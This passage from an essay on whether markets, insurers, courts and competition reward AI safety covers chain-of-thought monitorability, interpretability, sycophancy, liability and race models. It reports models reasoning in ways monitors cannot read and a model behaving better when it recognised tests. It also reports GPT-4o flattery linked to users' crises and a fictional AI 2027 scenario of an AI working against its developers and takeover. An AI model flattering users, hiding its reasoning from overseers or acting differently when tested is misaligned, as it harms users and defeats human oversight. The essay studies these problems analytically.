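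Companies also save money by training models to reason more briefly. In *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), Anwar, Bakker and colleagues trained an open model with 120 billion parameters this way. To measure the effect, they had another language model rate how clear and complete the reasoning was from 0 to 4, using a scale based on *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025). Leading models scored highly on such ratings in 2025.

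Shortening the reasoning lowered the average score on hard science questions from 3.79 to 3.48. With further training, Anwar and colleagues recovered 56% of that loss and kept 80% of the savings in length. On competition maths, they recovered only 24% of the loss and kept 73% of the savings. The sacrifice is modest, but a company would still have to give up a fifth or more of its savings for a gain in readability that its customers would probably never notice.

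Ordinary progress creates a stronger pressure. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that when a base model is better at predicting text, the models built on it can do more without a chain of thought. Some changes to a model's design have the same effect. OpenAI's measures are imperfect, but it expects models to become harder to monitor as they grow more capable.

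Every developer is trying to make its models better at predicting text, the skill measured by the "pretraining loss" curves that Kaplan and Pachocki published. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) gathered further evidence linking this skill to how much models can do without writing anything down, and asked all leading developers to publish measurements of that ability. If the link holds, models could come to do less of their reasoning in readable text without any company deciding that they should.

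### What developers promised and what they did

The paper by Korbak and colleagues was an attempt to prevent this. Its 41 authors included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, writing as individuals. They asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results with each new model and consider them when deciding what to train and release. If a model's reasoning became harder to read during training, for example, its developer might go back to an earlier version. They did not ask companies to show chains of thought to customers. Companies avoid doing this partly because rivals could learn from the reasoning, and a company whose customers read it would also be tempted to make it look respectable, which would make it less revealing.

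OpenAI adopted part of this programme. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) promised that the company would report monitorability for its leading reasoning models as long as monitorability remained an important part of its safety strategy. It also said that OpenAI aims not to put strong training pressure directly on chains of thought. The team released most of its tests so that competitors could report results too. OpenAI has since disclosed that it accidentally graded the chains of thought of several models during training. It found no clear loss of monitorability, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

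OpenAI's Astra tested the promise a few months later. At the start of September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI was using a technique that would reveal less of a model's thinking. In *Red Alert*, Marcus (2026), a prominent critic of the industry, accused the company of being about to cross a red line. Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, which sends its internal numbers through the same layers several times before it writes each word. It can therefore complete more steps without writing them down, although it still writes a chain of thought.

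OpenAI acknowledged the decline in the document it published with Astra, reporting that the model's chain of thought contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than those of earlier models (quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*). OpenAI kept its promise to report monitorability, but it had never promised to preserve it. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had co-written the 2025 paper and was now warning against a race towards models that can't be monitored. Under a European Union code of practice, the reporting that the 2025 paper requested also goes to regulators.

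Customers had little reason to object to hidden reasoning. People used GPT-6 Astra to read ciphers that had defeated experts, and a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, cheated less than any other model in Gray Swan's tests. Anyone comparing agents by their results would have rated GPT-6.2 Astra highly, regardless of how much of its reasoning was hidden.

OpenAI itself has more to lose. According to Marcus, it has admitted that better monitoring might have prevented its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, in *Loss of Oversight*, also note that overseers need to audit models before release and investigate incidents afterwards, and written reasoning helps with both. Yet *Astra is hard to monitor* describes a company with no promising replacement for chain-of-thought monitoring, and predicts that the method will very probably stop working for its present purpose within a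 year. Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argues that developers should not be free to trade scrutiny for capability, because accountability depends on scrutiny.

The problem may extend beyond one company. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports, based on the institute's pre-release tests of models, that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

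### The choice in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, imagines where such a choice could lead. Its fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AI agents to speed up its own research, with a Chinese competitor called DeepCent close behind. In early 2027 OpenBrain lets its agents reason in "neuralese", passing internal numbers from step to step much as Coconut does. According to the scenario, the attraction is that these numbers can carry more than 1,000 times as much information as a word chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000, which carries about 17 bits.

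In the fictional scenario "AI 2027", research accelerates, but staff at the AI company OpenBrain can no longer read what their agents are thinking. They have to ask for a summary or try to interpret the agents' internal numbers with crude tools. Later that year, they find evidence that their newest system is working against them, and a committee has to decide whether to keep using it while a competitor, DeepCent, is only months behind.

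The story has two endings. In one, the committee carries on because it fears losing, and AI systems eventually kill nearly everyone. In the other, OpenBrain returns to models that reason in readable English, which lets its researchers find and correct faults. It has time to do this because the US government gives it the computing power of its American rivals. In this story, competition leads OpenBrain to choose unreadable reasoning, and the company reverses that choice only after the government removes much of the competition.

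The story cannot show that this would happen, and its plot depends on neuralese becoming much more productive than English. Its authors guessed in 2025 that leading companies had not adopted neuralese because the gains were still small and it made training inefficient, which is consistent with the Coconut results. They expected the gains to outweigh the inefficiency by 2027. If the reports about Astra are right, one company has already found a partial version worth using.

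### Can understanding a model's internals pay for itself?

Unreadable reasoning would matter less if developers could read the network itself. Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* describes the state of this research in 2025. A single neuron in a language model usually responds to several unrelated concepts, so researchers look for combinations of neurons, called features, that each correspond to one concept. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in a mid-sized model and suspected that even a small one has a billion. Researchers can also trace how features trigger one another. For example, when a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, its "Texas" feature activates, followed by its "Austin" feature.

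Amodei expects customers to pay for interpretability. Some companies will not use AI in finance or safety-critical work because a few mistakes could be very harmful and nobody can put limits on the possible errors. In other fields the law prevents its use. Amodei gives the example of mortgage decisions, which lenders must be able to explain. Anthropic therefore planned to use interpretability to gain "a unique advantage" in such industries, and Amodei told competitors who disliked the idea to invest in the research themselves. If this works, companies will copy each other's investment in interpretability as readily as they copy better products.

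The Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, made a similar case to the US government in *Accelerating AI Interpretability to Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* (2025). It argued that understanding AI better would open up uses where unreliable black boxes are unacceptable, and so strengthen the American AI industry. But it also wanted the government to fund the research and to favour interpretable systems when it buys AI. Those proposals make most sense if private customers will not pay enough for interpretability on their own.

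Investors have put some money into the idea. Goodfire, a start-up that sells interpretability tools, raised $50 million in 2025, partly from Anthropic, and another $150 million in early 2026. Large AI developers now spend more than that in a week. One customer, the Japanese internet company Rakuten, uses Goodfire's probes to find personal information in messages so that it can be removed.

Developers have also begun to use the research on their own products. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic's researchers found features linked to the model recognising that it was being tested. When they suppressed those features, the model behaved somewhat worse, which suggested that it had done well on the tests partly because it recognised them. Google has put probes into Gemini to detect attempts at misuse. The probes need little extra computation because they reuse numbers the model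 has already computed.

These uses only partly support Amodei's argument. Rakuten and Google wanted an accurate, inexpensive detector, and a probe can detect misuse without explaining how the model works. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared simple probes with detectors built from features of the kind Anthropic had catalogued. The simple probes were better at recognising harmful requests, and even this team, which specialises in understanding models, cut back its work on the feature-finding method.

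Amodei's mortgage example is also weaker than it seems, because American lenders can already explain their decisions with scorecards or, if they use a black-box model, with estimated reasons for its output. Interpretability would give a competitive advantage only if it let lenders use models for work that scorecards cannot do, such as negotiating with a struggling borrower, and if regulators rejected the cheaper substitutes.

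Besides relying on customers, Amodei uses the same essay to ask governments to make companies disclose how they use interpretability in testing, and to restrict exports of advanced chips to China so that American companies have time to finish the research. Anthropic aimed to detect most problems in its models reliably by 2027, but Amodei thought a dependable "MRI for AI" might take five to ten years. Until then, a business that expects to release several models a year has to decide how to handle each one without that tool.

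## Do customers, insurers and courts reward aligned systems?

A developer that cannot explain its own model still knows far more about it than its customers do. Every developer assures customers that its model is safe, which takes no effort.

### Lemons and credence goods

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described what can happen when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. *A Market for Lemons?* (2024) recounts his example of the used-car market, where buyers cannot tell good cars from bad ones, which Americans call lemons.

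Suppose companies sell AI agents that keep a firm's accounts, and half of these companies test their agents thoroughly. A tested agent is worth $1,000 a year to a customer and costs $800 to supply. An untested one makes expensive mistakes, so it is worth only $400, but it costs $300 to supply. Customers who cannot tell them apart will pay no more than the average value, which is $700. At that price the careful companies lose $100 on every sale, so they leave the market or stop testing. Customers then realise that only untested agents remain, and they won't pay more than $400. A customer and a careful company would both have been better off trading a tested agent for $900, but the company had no way to prove that its agent was tested.

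With these numbers, careful companies can survive if they make up at least two-thirds of the market, because the average agent is then worth $800 or more. But any one of them could drop its tests, save $500 per customer and keep charging the same price.

A guarantee can let the maker of a tested AI agent undercut the maker of an untested one. If both promise to pay for every mistake, the promise costs the maker of the untested agent $600 a year, which brings the total cost of supplying it to $900. The promise adds very little for the tested agent, which costs about $800 to supply. Economists call this signalling. The guarantee works only if customers notice the mistakes and claim for them.

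Customers often can't reward aligned systems, because safety is largely a credence good, meaning a product whose quality buyers cannot judge even after using it. Car repairs are the usual example, since the owner can tell that the car runs again but never learns whether it needed the new part. Similarly, a company will notice an accounting agent's arithmetic errors when the books don't balance, but it may never find out that the agent would follow instructions hidden in a supplier's invoice, or may find out only when somebody sends such an invoice.

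*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested how people behave in a market where some AI systems are lemons, meaning low-quality. In each of ten rounds, participants could make a decision themselves, such as whether a hotel review was fake, or hand it to one of ten AI systems. Without information about quality, they used AI too little when lemons were rare and too much when lemons were common, even though overuse made their results worse. Buyers in Akerlof's model protect themselves by refusing to pay, but many of these participants kept choosing lemons.

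Showing participants each system's accuracy helped enough to make up for a doubling in the number of lemons, although it helped less when most systems were lemons. Participants who also saw a score for the quality of the data behind each system avoided the lemons but became too cautious, handing over only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time. A simple, truthful score may therefore provide most of the benefit of disclosure.

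Real customers find it harder to judge an AI system than participants in the experiment did. Participants found out how good a system was after using it, and nobody had an interest in misleading them, whereas AI companies choose which of their own test results to advertise. Erlei and colleagues point out that restaurants improved their hygiene when they had to display grades from an inspector. AI has few equivalents to these grades, and the closest, such as Gray Swan's public tests of how often agents cheat, are new and voluntary.

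### What consumers did about flattery

Personal advice is a credence good too. Someone who asks a chatbot whether they were right to stop speaking to their sister knows at once whether they like the answer but seldom finds out whether it was sound.

In April 2025 OpenAI was preparing an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had begun to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This probably weakened the main training signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI then tried several versions on a small share of its users. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that users preferred one version's answers and were more likely to return to it each day. In-house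 testers thought that this version felt wrong and was too eager to praise people. OpenAI had no formal test for sycophancy to check their impression, and it released the update on 25 April.

Users complained straight away. When one asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it.

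Customers quickly got rid of a version of ChatGPT whose flattery was obvious enough to be funny, but the version that OpenAI restored, from late March, was also sycophantic, as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged at the time. OpenAI kept it because it was better at maths, science and programming than earlier ones. Its flattery was harder to notice, and hundreds of millions of people went on using it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The chatbot did not necessarily cause all of these crises, but it gave a teenager instructions for tying a noose shortly before he killed himself.

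*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how common such flattery is and how it affects people. The researchers gave 11 leading models accounts of things people had done, and the models approved of the user's actions 49% more often than human advisers did. The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. Each received an answer that either took their side in a personal conflict or told them they were in the wrong. The table shows how the flattering answers changed people's views, compared with the critical ones.

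| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or a machine-like tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, with an answer labelled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real conflict, discussed in a live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

People rated the quality of the flattering answers 9% to 15% higher. In the first and third experiments, they also trusted the flattering model 6% to 9% more and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. They often described it as "objective" or "honest", so at least some of them wanted candid advice and believed they were getting it. A company selling them candid advice would have struggled to prove that its product was different.

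These experiments exaggerate the appeal of flattery because the alternative was a model that disapproved of what people had done. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) also included a neutral model. In that study, 500 people talked to unlabelled flattering, neutral and critical models, then chose one to continue with. The flattering model won 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, while those who chose the critical model tended to say that it gave the most objective advice. Nearly half of the participants chose a model that didn't flatter them, but a company that could offer only one personality would still do best with the flattering one.

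In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which agreed with users less and challenged delusions. Some users were furious and organised under the slogan #Keep4o, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within days. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyses 1,482 of these users' posts. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work.

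The posts came from only 381 accounts. Many people objected mainly that a product they had paid for was taken away without consulting them, so it would be unfair to read every post as a demand for flattery. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) examined a later collection of more than 57,000 posts and found that about one in ten concerned users' rights and the governance of AI.

OpenAI's managers nevertheless saw a commercial problem. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. The accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Altman announced that the company had dealt with the serious mental health issues and that customers could soon choose a friendlier personality.

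OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, when only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day, about 100,000 people according to Fortune (2026). By then OpenAI faced eight lawsuits alleging that the model's affirming answers had contributed to suicides and mental health crises, according to OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026). The company's announcement cited the shift in usage and did not mention the suits, but it said that the protesters' feedback had "directly shaped" the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Consumers failed to keep the model, but their liking for its warmth influenced its successors. Customers are badly placed, however, to judge whether OpenAI copied the warmth without the flattery.

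### What businesses pay for

Businesses ought to be better judges. They can run trials, hire experts and write guarantees into contracts, and they lose money when an agent makes mistakes.

In a 2024 survey of 600 American technology buyers by Menlo Ventures, an investment firm, companies moving to a new language model cited security and safety most often (46%), followed by price (44%), performance (42%) and new capabilities (41%). This is weak evidence that customers reward alignment, because the four reasons were nearly tied and "security and safety" covers two different concerns. A bank worried about a supplier leaking its customers' data could choose that answer without considering whether the model is aligned. Menlo is also a large investor in Anthropic, which markets itself on safety.

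In Menlo's 2025 survey of about 150 technical managers, only 11% said their companies had changed supplier in the previous year, while 66% said they had moved to a newer model from the same supplier. Menlo concluded that companies switched mainly to get better performance. It also estimated that Anthropic had 42% of the market for AI that writes code, twice OpenAI's share.

That last figure is the main reason Anthropic's sales cannot show that safety attracts customers. Its revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times as much as a year earlier, according to its securities filing that November. Some customers presumably chose Claude because they trusted it. Others chose it because it was good at programming, and the accounts do not separate the two groups. Customers cannot always separate the two reasons either, since a programmer who likes an agent that follows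 instructions and doesn't fake its results is paying for both ability and alignment.

A sudden revelation about how one supplier's model behaves would be better evidence if the product stayed the same and researchers could see whether customers left. Neither Menlo's surveys nor Anthropic's accounts provide such a test. They do show that a company can grow very fast while spending heavily on safety, so customers do not always desert such a company.

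### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the US government used its purchasing power to demand fewer limits on how it could use AI. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered in January that the Pentagon's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security work but kept its bans on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion, reports that Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to agree, but it refused.

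The Pentagon had a reasonable argument for choosing another supplier. Commanders don't want a supplier to be able to alter or withhold a system during an operation, and many people would prefer that elected governments, rather than companies, decide how a country defends itself. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own lawyer told the appeals court that a customer with those concerns can buy from somebody else.

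The government declared Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain and told all federal agencies to stop using its products. It also used a power that ordinary customers lack by banning defence contractors from doing any business with the company, "even if unrelated to the military" (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026).

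Anthropic challenged the measures in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws. The court in California sided with the company in March and again in August, when it called the government's supporting record "slim". The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer summarises the August ruling as finding that the government unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. On the other designation, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled against Anthropic by two to one on 25 September, finding that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks it probably will, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The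 case was still open in November.

Other AI companies could draw conclusions before the outcome was known. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight of them, including OpenAI and SpaceX, to use their AI on its classified networks. Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) explains that a presidential memorandum in June required contracts that stop suppliers from disabling or altering a system without the government's approval. The memorandum also told agencies to drop companies that repeatedly act against its policies, unless national security requires an exception. That exception matters because a developer with a model the government badly needs has more room to refuse than a weaker competitor. The National Security Agency, for instance, reportedly went on using Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding flaws in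 software.

The memorandum also requires AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Most alignment researchers want the same, so the government does reward alignment in the sense of a system doing what its user intends. It penalised Anthropic over the other sense, respect for the interests of people who are not the user. Those people could not outbid the Pentagon, although some members of the public showed support for the company. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store on the weekend after the deadline passed, but downloading a free app takes little effort, and some people were surely just curious.

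### Why insurers are backing away

Insurers could in principle reward safety even if no one cared about safety itself. A company with a safer AI system would make fewer claims and so pay a lower premium each year.

Several large insurers have tried to avoid the risk of covering AI. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from some business policies. Berkley's proposed wording would rule out claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusions. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American insurance industry, introduced optional clauses that remove generative AI from general liability cover.

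Opacity is one reason. An underwriter at the insurer Mosaic told the newspaper that the output of language models was too much of a black box. Insurers do cover other things they cannot explain, such as the human heart, but there they can calculate the risk from records of millions of deaths. For language models they have only a few years of claims, which become a poorer guide with each new model.

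The other reason is that many customers use the same few models. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million loss from AI in a given year. If the losses are independent, it should expect about 100 of them, costing $100 million in total, and $130 million will almost always be enough to pay the claims. If all the firms depend on one model and a single fault would affect them all, the expected cost is the same, but it comes from a 1% chance of losing $10 billion, which would bankrupt an insurer that had set aside $130 million.

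A blanket insurance exclusion for AI does little to encourage alignment because it applies equally to the best-behaved and worst-behaved agents. It makes using any AI riskier for a business. Workers' compensation laws in early twentieth-century America similarly had little effect on small firms that paid the same premium however many workers they injured.

Specialist insurers are trying to base premiums on the quality of the AI system. Armilla, a Canadian start-up working with underwriters at Lloyd's of London, began selling cover in 2025 for mistakes by chatbots and other AI tools. It assesses a model first, and the policy can pay out if the model's performance later falls well below its initial level. This is close to the guarantee in the accounting agents example, but with the backing of an outside expert. Such cover suits faults that lower a model's measured performance. An insurer would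 find it much harder to set a premium for a model that behaves well only during tests.

### What courts can make companies pay for

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the attorneys general of eight other states followed in October. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the eight allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits. It says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry.

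The states' complaint about OpenAI's public assurances is directly relevant to the market for lemons, in which buyers can't tell good products from bad ones. If false safety claims are expensive, customers have more reason to believe the claims companies still make. But a company might also respond by claiming less and changing nothing else, which would leave parents no better informed.

The threat of lawsuits has probably made ChatGPT somewhat safer already. After the parents of a teenager who killed himself sued in August 2025, OpenAI added alerts for parents and announced age checks. Not every improvement came from legal pressure, since OpenAI had released GPT-5, which flatters users less, before that suit.

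These cases are also unusually easy to prove because the victims' conversations with ChatGPT survive in plain English. When an AI agent working for one person harms another, the victim may never learn that an AI was involved. Even if they do, they may have to show that a careful developer would have prevented the harm, which is difficult when no developer can explain why its model acted as it did.

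The hardest problem for liability is harm that exceeds the assets of the company that caused it. A company can't lose more than it owns, so it has no financial reason to care how far the damage would exceed that amount. Suppose a developer with assets of $500 billion runs a 1% risk each year of causing $5 trillion of damage, and could halve the risk for $10 billion a year. The precaution would prevent an average of $25 billion of damage a year (0.5% of $5 trillion), well above its cost, but it would save the developer only $2.5 billion (0.5% of $500 billion), so a developer that cares only about money won't take it. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. Its shareholders have even less at stake, because they can spread their money over many companies.

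The usual remedy is to make companies buy insurance for the full amount, as many countries do for drivers. That cannot work for losses no insurer will cover, and Anthropic has told its investors that a catastrophe might exceed the capacity of the whole insurance industry. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed an alternative in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When a small accident reveals that a developer also risked an uninsurable one, the court would add the expected cost of that risk to the damages. If an accident costing $10 million had one chance in a thousand of becoming a $5 trillion catastrophe, the developer would pay an extra $5 billion.

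Weil's proposal has a major advantage: it charges for the risk before a catastrophe that could leave no one alive to collect damages. But it requires juries to estimate the probability of an unprecedented disaster, and experts' estimates differ by a factor of a hundred or more. It would also require a change in American law, because the Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the actual harm, and here they would be 500 times the harm. The proposal also does nothing about a system whose first serious accident is the catastrophe.

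### Which harms have a price

Consumers penalise developers for faults they can see, such as absurd flattery. Businesses penalise them for errors that cost money, and the Pentagon penalises them for disobedience. Insurers are willing to set premiums for losses that happen often and affect one customer at a time. Courts can make a company pay for an injury if the victim can trace the injury to the company and the company has enough money.

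Some harms are too small for customers, insurers or courts to act on. In a three-week trial with 1,364 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that those who discussed their lives with a flattering model became slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people, rating them 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who had a neutral model. Few people would sue or cancel a subscription over a fifth of a point, but the total harm would be large if hundreds of millions of users were similarly affected.

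Other harms fall on people who have no contract with anybody involved. An American whom the government watches using AI is not the developer's customer, and may have no case in court if the surveillance is lawful. Anthropic's contract terms were meant to protect such people, and the buyer penalised the company for those terms.

The gap between the damage an AI system does and what the company responsible pays for it is largest when a system that passed its tests causes a catastrophe. Until that happens, customers see a good product and insurers receive no claims. Afterwards, courts can't make the company pay more than it has.

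## Does a race between developers lead them to spend less on safety?

A developer that would lose everything in a catastrophe may still cut back on safety to keep up with its rivals. Economists and computer scientists use race models to study why this happens. In these models, developers trade safety against speed to be first. Competition makes developers less careful in most of the models, but the models differ on how large this effect is and on whether developers take more care when rivals know more about each other.

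### A race to build the first powerful AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

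A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards its rivals. The team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and one leads by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. Staying behind is worth s(1 − e) to the second team, because the leader succeeds with probability s and the second team values that success at 1 − e. Overtaking is worth almost s − Δ, the second team's own chance of success. It will therefore overtake if s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

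With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, so the risk of disaster is 70%. If enmity falls to 0.5, safety rises to 0.6 and the risk falls to 40%. The leader cannot do better than that. If it chose 0.8, the second team would choose a safety level just below 0.5 and win, because its expected payoff would be almost 0.5, compared with 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 if it stayed behind.

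The second team never wins in this model, but the leader's safety depends entirely on how close behind the second team is and how much that team minds losing. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend reducing enmity through measures such as joint projects, shared technology and mergers. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds to their model an advance promise by developers to give away a large part of any enormous profits, which makes winning less valuable and weakens the incentive to neglect safety.

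### Why it can be safer not to know

Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams take more risks when they know more about capabilities. In their model, each team's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to a maximum, and the higher the maximum, the more ability matters relative to cutting corners. Their formulas give the following risks of disaster for two teams.

| Maximum capability | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
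|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

A team that knows nothing about capabilities has little to gain from reducing safety. In the second row, cutting safety by one percentage point raises the team's chance of winning by only half a point and makes the AI less safe in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, so the team gains nothing overall. A team that knows it is level with its rival has more reason to cut safety, because even the smallest cut could decide the race. The rival knows this too, so each undercuts the other until little safety is left.

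If each team knows only its own capability, the risk comes from weak teams, which cut corners to have any chance of winning and sometimes win because their rival is even weaker. When enmity is low, as in the third row, this is more dangerous than when teams also know each other's capabilities. The risk is never higher when teams know no one's capability, not even their own, than in either of these cases. But a race with many teams can still be dangerous then, since the 0% risk in the second row rises to 60% with five teams instead of two.

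The finding depends on the extreme assumption that the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) let luck affect who wins. Teams that learn they are close still compete dangerously, but many others learn that they are so far apart that spending less on safety would hardly change their chances of winning. When luck matters enough, the race is safer if all teams know each other's capabilities than if each knows only its own. Real AI development involves a lot of luck, so this version seems the better guide.

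Emery and colleagues also allow a losing team's AI to cause a disaster, which seems realistic, since a company in second place doesn't usually switch off its models. This makes the race more dangerous, because losers tend to be the teams that took the fewest precautions, and every team is tempted to rely on the others' precautions.

### When companies copy the winners

The teams in these models work out their best strategy in advance. *To regulate or not* (2019), by the computer scientist The Anh Han and colleagues, instead uses an evolutionary model in which companies copy competitors that are doing better. A race consists of a fixed number of development steps. Safe companies pay for precautions at every step, while unsafe ones skip them and move faster, but may lose their winnings in a disaster.

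Suppose unsafe companies are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, and the prize for finishing first is worth 100, far more than anything earned or spent during the race. In the time a safe company needs for one race, two safe competitors earn 50 each. If nothing goes wrong, two unsafe competitors earn 75 each in that time, because they finish sooner and can start another race. An unsafe company competing against a safe one then earns 150, and its rival earns nothing.

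If the risk of disaster is instead 50%, two unsafe companies earn an average of 37.5 each, which is less than two safe companies would each earn. But when half of all companies are safe and half are unsafe, a safe company earns an average of 25 and an unsafe one about 56, so companies copy the unsafe ones. Unsafe development spreads from this even mix at any risk below about 78%, but above 33% companies would be better off if all of them were safe.

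When the risk of disaster is below 33%, the companies as a group do better without precautions, and a regulator who required them would hold back a profitable technology. This calculation includes only the companies' own losses, so precautions can be worthwhile at a much lower risk if a disaster also harms other people.

### How many competitors?

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at most intellectual work. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, when the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry devotes a larger share to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

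When more than a critical number of firms are racing to build AGI, they keep going even though each expects building it to do the firm more harm than good. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. This could help explain why some executives warn of disaster while spending billions on the technology that might cause it. It would also give them a selfish reason to ask for regulation, since a rule that binds everyone relieves each firm of the pressure to keep up.

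The same critical number of firms determines whether limits on computing power help. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. In a crowded market they also make it more dangerous, but when there are few firms, each spends enough of the extra resources on safety to reduce the danger. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues therefore suggest that a government might limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain. They also see merit in a cautious public project, which would offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private firms to slow down. Limiting competition this way has drawbacks that a model of catastrophe leaves out, since two or three protected firms would probably charge customers more and give their owners a great deal of power.

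According to UChicago News, if one company convincingly commits to going slower and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down too. But in Gan's model, in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), rivals slow only part of the way, so one company's restraint achieves much less than a rule for all of them.

Gan models the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three competing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule set their research spending at the level that is best for the three together, they would take 69 months and the chance would be about 4%. Requiring each company to use a quarter of its computing power for safety, five times as much as it otherwise would, lowers the chance only to 54%, because the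 companies keep racing.

The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, and Gan sets the strength of competition so that the companies choose the speed in that scenario. The figures are therefore not forecasts, and the comparison between policies is more useful than any single number. That comparison suggests that rules on safety spending or audits leave most of the danger in place unless they also limit speed, which the White House accord of September 2026 does not do.

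Gan also finds that companies would slow to the coordinated pace if each published its discoveries immediately, because none could get ahead. Real companies publish late or not at all, and foreign competitors can read what they do publish.

### When would two firms slow down by themselves?

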